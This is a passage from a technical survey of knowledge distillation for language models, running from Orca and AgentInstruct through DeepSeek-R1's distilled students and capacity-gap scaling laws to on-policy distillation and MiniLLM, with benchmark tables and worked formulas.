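Orca had earlier tied ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard but now trailed it by more than seven points. On AGIEval as a whole, it scored 45.7 to ChatGPT's 53.1. Mitra and colleagues warned that such scores can change with the version of ChatGPT and the wording of the prompts, so the earlier tie may not have meant much.

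Orca's scores also varied widely between skills, which the averages don't show. It did better than ChatGPT on LSAT reading, where the passage contains the information needed, but scored only half as high as ChatGPT on SAT mathematics and a third as high on the school problems in GSM8K. Training on six million explained answers had done little for its arithmetic. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had trained the same base model on human-written solutions to mathematics problems, and it scored 40.0 on GSM8K, although they tested it differently. A student model seems to need many examples of a particular skill to learn it, as well as practice in explaining.

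Orca beat LLaMA-2-Chat 13B by 14 points on BIG-Bench Hard, but GPT-4 rated its conversation lower. The first imitation models had shown the opposite pattern, impressing judges but doing poorly on tests. This reversal is the strongest sign that explanation tuning passed on more than style.

Some of the gaps between small models' scores, however, reflect the format of their answers. The scoring software searched each response for a final choice and gave no credit if it couldn't find one. WizardLM 13B, which was also trained on the output of OpenAI's models, scored 0% on judging whether arguments were valid and 1% on yes-or-no questions about causes. Guessing would have earned about 50% on either, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer the software could find. Training on millions of exercises with definite answers helps a model avoid such failures without necessarily improving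 its reasoning.

### Orca 2 and the choice of strategy

Mitra and colleagues found that a general instruction to explain didn't always get the teacher's best answer. They gave GPT-4 a story of five shuffled sentences and asked for the correct order, which was 42351. With no special instruction, it answered 43152. When told to think step by step, it answered 43521. When told to answer and then explain, it gave 43152 again, but its explanation put the sentences in the correct order. It answered correctly only when given a five-part procedure, which included finding the theme, looking for causes and effects, and choosing an opening sentence before ordering the rest.

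The third response would make a particularly bad training record, because the explanation doesn't support the answer. The researchers also argued that the best strategy for a teacher may not suit its student. GPT-4 can often directly answer a question that a small model would need to work through. So they wanted Orca 2 to learn several strategies, such as answering at once, working step by step, or recalling relevant facts first, and to choose between them.

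Orca 2 first used the original Orca's performance to decide which strategy each kind of task required. It sorted 1,448 FLAN tasks into 126 groups, with a detailed system message for each group, and collected the teacher's answers under those messages. Before training the student, it replaced the detailed messages with a single generic one describing the model as a cautious assistant that follows instructions carefully, a step it calls prompt erasing.

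The student doesn't see the five-part procedure during training, so it has to learn to use the procedure whenever it is given a shuffled story, rather than to follow it when asked. A related technique, context distillation, dates from 2021. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model writes detailed responses under long instructions, then trains on those responses paired with shorter instructions.

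The new dataset had about 817,000 records, which the researchers combined with Orca's six million. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Orca 2 took about 80 hours on 32 graphics processors. That version outscored the much larger LLaMA-2-Chat 70B on most of the reasoning tests, but these results are weak evidence about the effect of prompt erasing, because Orca 2 also had a better base model than Orca and its new data included 160,000 mathematics problems, some of them from GSM8K's training set. Its GSM8K score was more than double Orca's, while its score on BIG-Bench Hard, for which it had no such training, was only 2.4 points higher.

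The researchers also tested Orca 2 with and without the generic message from its training. With the message, the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher on GSM8K (65.7 versus 59.1) and on questions that involve counting or calculating with facts from a passage (70.9 versus 58.0). But when it summarised documents or answered questions from them, the rate of unsupported statements, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 11% to 29%. The model was adding conclusions from its own reasoning, many of them true, that the source didn't contain. Reasoning can therefore be a disadvantage in tasks that require staying close to a text.

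Training on explanations doesn't necessarily give a model new knowledge, so Mitra and colleagues suggested using Orca 2 to reason about information supplied in the prompt, or specialising it for a narrow field. They also found that worked examples in the prompt helped it less than they helped larger models. They released Orca 2 for research only.

### AgentInstruct and the generation of tasks

Most of the questions used to train Orca and Orca 2 came from existing collections, which limited their number and range. In *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024), largely the same Microsoft team had models write the questions as well as the answers, starting from ordinary web pages, textbook chapters and computer code. The team divided the work among "agents", here meaning copies of a language model with different instructions and, in some cases, tools such as a search engine or a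 calculator.

One of the team's examples starts with a web page about uric acid. An agent rewrites it as a short argument that high uric acid levels increase the risk of heart disease. Another agent writes an LSAT-style multiple-choice question asking which fact would most strengthen the argument. A third suggests ways to make the question harder, and a fourth carries them out, for instance by adding a tempting wrong option about a drug trial. Other agents turn passages into unanswerable questions, so that the student also learns to recognise them.

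The team set up such procedures for 17 skills and produced about 22 million records. They added 3.8 million older records, including data from Orca and Orca 2, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral, on the combined set to produce Orca-3. They also trained the same base model on the older records alone and named it Orca-2.5, so comparing the two models can show what the new data contributed.

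| Test | Orca-2.5 (older data) | Orca-3 (older and new data) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| MMLU | 60.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 |

The gains on the first four tests are large for a model of the same size with the same pretraining. But Orca-3 also had nearly seven times as much data, so the gains don't show that generated questions are better than existing ones. GPT-4's score of 67.1 on MMLU probably reflects how the test was run, because the same group had measured it at 80.6 a year earlier. The table therefore doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model knows more than GPT-4. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, the new data made almost no difference.

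A medical test supports the earlier advice to supply small models with information. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, Orca-3 scored 27.8 from memory and 58.2 with retrieved documents. Mistral's own assistant version of the same base model scored only 30.2 with the same documents. The AgentInstruct training data for this skill contained no medical documents, so Orca-3's ability to use sources extended to a field that the data didn't cover.

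Mitra and colleagues noted that people still had to design the procedure for every skill, that running many agents is expensive, and that errors or biases in the source documents could pass into the data. Training took about 200 hours on 152 graphics processors, which is roughly twelve times the processor time used for Orca 2, although the student model was about half the size.

### What remains of the recipe

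Microsoft kept parts of the method in its later work. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter student model and names the Orca models among its forerunners. The central step in training it was still supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

Orca 2's developers had chosen a strategy for each group of tasks. Abdin and colleagues matched training to the student more precisely by selecting individual questions at the limit of what it could already do. Where a question had no reference answer, they took the most common answer from a strong model and checked how often a weaker model agreed with it. They kept the questions on which the two models' answers differed meaningfully, reasoning that a student learns little from questions it can already answer.

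The safety training still used prompt erasing. The teacher answered sensitive questions under detailed guidelines, which the researchers removed before training so that the student would learn the behaviour without needing them. This only partly worked, because the student tended to repeat versions of the guidelines in its reasoning.

They dropped two other parts of Orca's recipe. Varying the system message made the student more robust to unfamiliar messages but slightly lowered its average scores with the standard one, so they used a single fixed message. They also skipped the first stage of training with an easier teacher. When they compared teachers, o3-mini was consistently better when set to reason at greater length.

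The biggest change was the length of the explanations. Phi-4-reasoning's 1.4 million training records totaled 8.3 billion tokens, an average of about 5,900 each. Orca 2 had been trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, each of which could hold several records.

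## Long reasoning traces and the limits of a small student

Phi-4-reasoning's training records were so long because its teacher was a reasoning model. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Orca's teacher wrote a paragraph of explanation because a system message told it to, whereas a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens by default, including false starts and checks. It learns to do this mostly on problems whose answers software can verify.

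### How a teacher learns to reason at length

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed account of how such a model is made. It began with a base model of 671 billion parameters and used only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. Software then gave each attempt a reward for reaching the right answer and for keeping to the required format. Mathematics problems had known answers, and programs had to pass a set of tests. The training procedure compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

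advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer. Even so, the responses grew steadily longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built the final model, R1, by adding readable examples and further rounds of training.

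A longer reasoning trace gives a model more computation to spend on a problem, but length alone doesn't explain R1's higher score. R1 solved 61.8% of a collection of competition problems from 2024, using an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Within a single long trace, a model can build on and correct its earlier steps, which it can't do across separate attempts.

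### DeepSeek's students

Answers that software can check also make it easier to select good training text. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only those with the right answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 records. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation, largely from its earlier model V3. The full set had 804,745 records with an average of 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Nearly half the records were mathematics and a quarter were code.

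In one published record, the problem comes down to finding a positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The reasoning trace contains a derivation of this expression, followed by "Wait, that seems too simplified" and a second pass through the derivation. It then sets the square equal to m², so that (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The two factors must be 1 and 289 or 17 and 17, but 17 and 17 would make n zero. That leaves m = 145 and n = 12, and the trace includes a check that 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². A short, tidy solution follows the trace. A student that trains on this record learns to produce the doubts and checks as well as the algebra.

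DeepSeek fine-tuned four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on the full set. It used only supervised fine-tuning, with two or three passes over the data. In the table, MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style math problems, GPQA Diamond contains hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
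|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

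The smallest student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but got only about half its score in programming. On the science questions, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mathematics had an advantage because it was the largest part of the training data and the 1.5B and 7B students started from base models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The comparison with GPT-4o also favours the students because they could write far more before answering.

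DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems only from competitions held before 2023 and removed any that overlapped with the tests, so the students are unlikely to have learned the AIME 2024 answers from its training data. This filtering didn't cover the data Alibaba and Meta used to pretrain the base models.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A small model might also learn to reason at length without a teacher, through the reinforcement learning used to train R1. DeepSeek tried this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, training it for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled student built on the same base model scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%.

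DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to make a capable small model. This holds for a developer that already has a strong teacher. The student's advantage came from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already paid for on a model about 20 times as large. DeepSeek also thought that going beyond the best existing models would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

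DeepSeek worried that newer base models might have been trained on reasoning traces, so in a smaller experiment it repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. A small model can therefore learn some of this reasoning without a teacher model. DeepSeek's early attempts with other models of similar size had failed, however, because the responses grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Reinforcement learning can also be applied to distilled students. DeepSeek expected this to improve its own students substantially but left the work to other researchers.

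### When long traces make a small student worse

DeepSeek trained all its students on the same long traces, so we can't tell from their scores whether shorter ones would have suited the smaller students better. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using ten Qwen and Llama students that had already been trained as assistants. They used 7,500 mathematics problems and varied only the solutions.

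The first comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. In the second, both teachers wrote ordinary solutions, but one had 72 billion parameters and the other had 3 billion. Each score below is an average over five mathematics tests, ranging from school problems to AIME.

| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
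|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

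Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all the larger ones did better with long traces. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, and only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7 points, which is more than the difference between long and short solutions for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

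The researchers suggested that small students lack the subject knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. In support, they found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size, and gained more from the large teacher. Small base models generally had more trouble than models already trained as assistants. The tokens whose probabilities changed most relative to others were mainly words like "wait", "But" and "Let". The students had learned the style of long traces, but the smallest couldn't use it to solve more problems.

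These results seem to conflict with those of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which scored 83.9% on MATH-500 after training on long traces alone. But that student had a specialised base model and over a hundred times as many training examples. The testing also differed. Li, Yue and colleagues had each student always choose the most likely next token, a setting DeepSeek avoided because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves. This may account for some of the small students' losses. Three billion parameters is therefore not a fixed limit below which long traces stop working.

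A mixture of long and short solutions worked better than either kind alone. Trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long traces alone. Mixing the two teachers' solutions in the same proportions gave 45.8. Training only on traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave 33.5.

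### Why the best teacher need not be the strongest

The capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student, also appears when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025) studied the gap in pretraining, where the student matches these probabilities on ordinary web text. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They aimed to predict a student's loss on new text before training the student.

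For ordinary pretraining, a model's loss U follows a well-established pattern:

U = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Larger models and more data both lower the loss, with diminishing returns.

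For distillation, the researchers write the student's loss S in terms of the teacher's loss T:

S = T + T^(−c) · [1 + (T/(d·U))^(1/f)]^(−g·f) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

Here U is the loss that the same student would have reached through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens, and the constants have new values. The final bracket with its exponent is the student term, which gets smaller as the student gets larger or trains for longer. An unlimited student would have a student term of zero and match its teacher's loss.

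The teacher's loss has two opposite effects. A better teacher lowers the first T, but it raises T^(−c), which multiplies the student term. The square bracket makes the balance depend on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. For a strong teacher, the bracket is close to 1, so with K for the student term the law simplifies to

S ≈ T + K/T^c.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T^(c+1) = cK, where T is the best teacher's loss. Any improvement in the teacher beyond that point makes the student worse. A larger or longer-trained student has a lower K, so its best teacher is stronger. The table uses invented values, with c = 2, to show the effect.

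| Teacher's loss | Loss of a weaker student (K = 5) | Loss of a stronger student (K = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.30 | 2.90 |
| 2.1 | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| 1.7 | 3.43 | 2.57 |

The teacher with a loss of 1.7 is the best model of the three and the best teacher for the stronger student, but the worst teacher for the weaker one. In the real experiments, the KL divergence between student and teacher always grew as the teacher improved. Better teachers were harder for the students to match, and eventually this hurt the students' performance more than the teacher's better predictions helped it.

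The fitted law predicted students' losses to within about 1%. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's parameters and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small, long-trained teacher can have the same effect as a large, briefly trained one. This finding corrects the common description of the capacity gap as a matter of size. Training the student on more data can also make a stronger teacher useful. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a developer could work out the best teacher's size from the student's size alone. Busbridge and colleagues explain the proportional relationship reported in earlier work as a special case that holds when each teacher has trained on the most efficient amount of data for its size.

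They also found that, with enough data or computation, a student trained directly on text does at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient when the training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

The law doesn't apply directly to reasoning traces, because it concerns probabilities on web text and predicts loss rather than correct answers. The advice to choose a teacher by testing the student still applies. A developer who instead picks the top model on a leaderboard may get a worse student and pay more for the teacher's computation.

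### Finding the solutions a student can use

Even a well-chosen teacher writes some solutions that a particular student can't follow. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called prefix recovery for finding these solutions before training. The student receives the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a correct solution and tries to complete the rest, four times from each point. The score is the share of the 12 attempts that reach the right answer.

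The researchers tested three Qwen3 models on the same 1,000 solutions. The average score was 71.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for 1.7 billion and 91.9% for 4 billion. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning the smallest model had little success with them. On these, the smallest model scored 48.0% and the largest 84.8%. On the other half, even the smallest model scored 94.0%.

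The smallest model struggled mostly with the earlier steps. It scored 66 points lower on fragile solutions than on the others after seeing a quarter of the solution, but only 23 points lower after seeing three-quarters. It could often finish the calculation once the hard part had been done for it. A training example with a correct answer can therefore contain a step that the student is unlikely to produce itself.

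The study also looked at when matching a teacher's full probabilities is worthwhile. After such training on school mathematics, the 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points on a set of olympiad problems and the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 2.6. A 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter one lost a point. Gains on programming problems also shrank as the students got larger, from 3.7 points to 0.6. This fits the idea that smaller students have more solutions they can't yet use, and that training on the teacher's alternatives helps them use those solutions.

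The evidence for that trend is fairly weak. The 3.7-point gain on the programming test amounts to only six of its 164 problems, and the researchers trained with a single random seed. They also updated all the weights of the two smaller students but used a more limited method for the larger ones, so size wasn't the only difference. They suggest developers could rewrite or break up the solutions with low scores.

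### Building traces from the student's own attempts

The teacher can also edit the student's work, so that the result stays close to how the student already reasons. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, REDIST, in *Beyond the Answer*. They used questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country.

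The student makes four attempts at each question, and software selects one, preferring those with the right answer. If the selected attempt is right, the teacher revises the reasoning to remove unsupported statements and state the connections between facts. If it is wrong, the teacher also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to support it. An untrained copy of the student then reads the question, the passages and each candidate trace. Software discards the traces that don't lead the copy to the right answer, and from the rest keeps the one that makes it most confident in that answer.

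The student trains on the selected traces followed by the correct answers. A trace may have hundreds of tokens and an answer only a few, so the method gives the answer extra weight:

L = (1 − α) L(trace and answer) + α L(answer),

with α set to 0.15. All of the editing takes place before training, and the finished student works without the teacher.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts. They then tested it on new MuSiQue questions, on 2Wiki and HotpotQA, which also require combining facts, and on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long texts. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

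| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on answers alone greatly improved the student on MuSiQue, the kind of question it was trained on, but made it worse on the other three sets. A developer who tested only on MuSiQue would have missed the decline. REDIST did best on all four sets, though its gain on QuALITY, the set least similar to the training questions, was under two points.

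Training worked much better when the teacher started from the student's own attempt. When the teacher wrote new reasoning without seeing the attempt, the student scored 48.3% on 2Wiki instead of 68.6%, lower than before any training. The choice of teacher also mattered, but the number of attempts a teacher could fix was a poor guide to how much the student learned from its edits. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters repaired slightly more failed attempts than a Qwen3 model with 14 billion, but the student trained on Gemma's edits scored 62.4% on 2Wiki, compared with 68.6% for the student trained on Qwen3's.

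REDIST also beat training on answers alone for three other students, but it wasn't always the best method. For a 4-billion-parameter student tested on 2Wiki, selecting existing traces by the probability the student assigned to them did slightly better (63.5% against 63.0%).

### What a distilled student's weights retain

Test scores show whether distillation worked, but not what it changed inside the student. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for those changes in the weights of three students, each with at most about a billion parameters. They made the teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions. As the short-answer model's share increased, the teachers at some point abruptly stopped writing long working.

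The students trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and stores the changes in small added matrices. In this study, the changes to each part of the network lay along 16 directions. Among students whose teachers still wrote long reasoning traces, 5 to 8 of these directions were largely the same.

When the researchers removed the shared directions, at most 10% of the students' uses of "wait" and similar words remained. Responses to MATH-500 problems shrank from an average of 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the same students had scored before any distillation. The training had taught them to write like a reasoning model while making them worse at mathematics, much as the False Promise study's students had picked up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy.

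The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the shared directions at double strength to students that had learned to give short answers. The hesitant style returned, but the students rarely finished a response.

These directions may hold more than the reasoning style. In two of the three groups of teachers, removing the directions returned the students to roughly their untrained behaviour, so they may contain most of what the training had added. The students also trained on only about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, and those trained on the longest traces got stuck repeating themselves in 14% to 80% of responses. Kim and colleagues cite Luo and others, who found that training on a little long reasoning makes small students worse and that more data fully repairs the damage only in larger ones. The study by Kim and colleagues shows what remains when distillation of long reasoning fails,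 and a successful student such as DeepSeek's may have changed in other ways.

### How well each ability transfers

DeepSeek tested its students only on mathematics, code and science, so the results don't directly measure factual recall or performance on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME, but three points better on GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge. We would expect this if facts come mainly from pretraining, though the two base models differ in more than size. REDIST doesn't test recall, because its questions came with the passages needed to answer them.

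Agent tasks are harder to teach from fixed records. As Song and Zheng explain, an agent's actions change what it sees next, and feedback on a decision may come much later. A student that opens the wrong file, for example, is soon in a situation that the teacher's record doesn't cover. Even R1 improved less on agent tasks than in mathematics. It resolved 49.2% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 42.0% for V3, and DeepSeek said it had used little reinforcement learning data for such problems.

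| Ability | How well it transfers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Format and style | Very well, often from little data | The 2023 imitation models closely copied ChatGPT's layout and tone. Small students learned the style of long reasoning even as their accuracy fell (Kim and colleagues). |
| Arithmetic and code | Well with many checked traces, but less reliably in the smallest students | A 32B student scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, and a 1.5B student scored 83.9% and 16.9% (*DeepSeek-R1*). With 7,500 problems, students up to 3B did better with short solutions (Li, Yue and colleagues). |
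| Factual recall | Poorly, since the student depends mostly on its own pretraining | Broad imitation of ChatGPT lowered LLaMA's scores on factual questions, though narrow training raised them. Orca-3 did far better on medical questions with documents than from memory. |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Unevenly, depending on the training text | After training on MuSiQue, a student's 2Wiki score fell from 51.6% to 47.9% with answers alone but rose to 68.6% with fitted traces. The gain on the less similar QuALITY was 1.7 points (Li, Shi and colleagues). |
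| Long agent tasks | Largely untested in these studies | DeepSeek published no agent scores for its students. Fixed records can't cover every situation that a student's own actions create (Song and Zheng). |

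## Teachers that correct the student's own attempts

Training on fixed records leaves gaps in ordinary text as well as in agent tasks. A student trained on a teacher's finished solutions learns to continue from the teacher's steps, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If it wrongly writes that 41 ÷ 6 is about 7.8 halfway through a problem, it may never have seen an example of how to recover. On-policy distillation fills this gap by having the student write the text and the teacher score it.

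### How small errors compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in programs that learn tasks such as steering a car in a racing game by copying an expert. If a learner makes mistakes at a rate e in the situations the expert gets into, it can make more than the expected eT mistakes over a task of T steps, because one mistake can put it in a situation it never saw in training, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. A mistake at the first step could then result in T mistakes in total, one at the second step in T − 1, and so on.

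In the worst case, the total is therefore on the order of eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound. The total does grow with the square of T in one known problem, where a program predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions. The formula Ross and colleagues cite for that problem gives about 4.7 mistakes at these values.

The result is a reason for caution about long outputs, but it isn't a forecast for language models. At the same error rate, eT² exceeds the number of steps once there are more than 1,000 steps. Many odd word choices do no harm, and a reasoning model can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. Researchers have disagreed about how much the mismatch between training and use damages generated text.

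Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert provides the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is e, its extra loss is at most uTe, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover with a loss of three steps, the limit in the example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.3. When a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger therefore depends on an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes.

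### The training loop

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version of the loop for language models:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and software records the probability p it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its own probability q for the same tokens. It writes nothing, so it can process a whole response in one pass.
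3. Software gives each token a score, r = ln(q/p).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the student gives it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is ln(0.6/0.1), or about +1.8. A token scores zero if both models give it the same probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for the whole response, which can mark an answer as wrong but doesn't show where the error is.

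One of the lab's examples is a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its worst scores to tokens that began the phrases that led to the student's mistake. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was easy to predict from everything before it. The scores located the mistake much more precisely than a mark of "wrong" would have.

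### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the score equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)].

This is the reverse KL divergence. The classic distillation loss uses the forward version, KL(q‖p). The two lead to different compromises when the student can't match the teacher exactly. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the conditions under which they produce the same student, such as enough capacity, rarely hold for language models.

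Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and a small student can manage only one of two rough fits to the teacher. (A real student could match three probabilities exactly, but not the probabilities for every possible text.)

| | "late" | "delayed" | "lately" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student that spreads its probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
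| Student that commits to one word | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the committed student for giving "delayed" almost no probability. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's own probability, so it penalises the other student for writing the ungrammatical "lately" a third of the time. Minimising forward KL would produce the student that spreads its probability, and minimising reverse KL would produce the one that commits.

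For a chatbot, a student that commits to one kind of answer is usually better, since a user sees one response and wants it to be correct. But the student's responses are less varied. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL puts little direct penalty on a student for never trying good alternatives.

### MiniLLM and GKD

Two research groups brought these ideas to language models in June 2023, the same month as Orca. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used reverse KL over whole responses. Each token's score includes the scores of all the tokens after it. If a response began by treating the ice-cube question as arithmetic, any later disagreements with the teacher that this caused would therefore also lower the scores of those early tokens.

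Adding up so many scores makes the signal noisy. Small students also sometimes wrote repetitive text that the teacher scored highly, and the sum favoured short responses, even empty ones. The researchers reduced the noise by computing each token's immediate score exactly, over the whole vocabulary. They also mixed the teacher's probabilities into the student's choice of words, with a weight of 20%, and adjusted the scores for length.

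The researchers compared MiniLLM with training on fixed text, using about 12,500 human-written instructions. The table shows GPT-4's scores for the students' responses as a percentage of its scores for reference answers.

| Student (teacher) | Human-written answers | Teacher's probabilities on those answers | Teacher's own answers | MiniLLM | Teacher's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 340M (1.5B) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 |
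| GPT-2 760M (1.5B) | 50.7 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| OPT 1.3B (13B) | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA 7B (13B) | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

MiniLLM scored highest in each case, beating the best alternative by anywhere from 0.3 to 8 points. Style can raise GPT-4's scores, as it did for the first imitation models, but volunteers who compared the LLaMA students' responses also preferred MiniLLM's.

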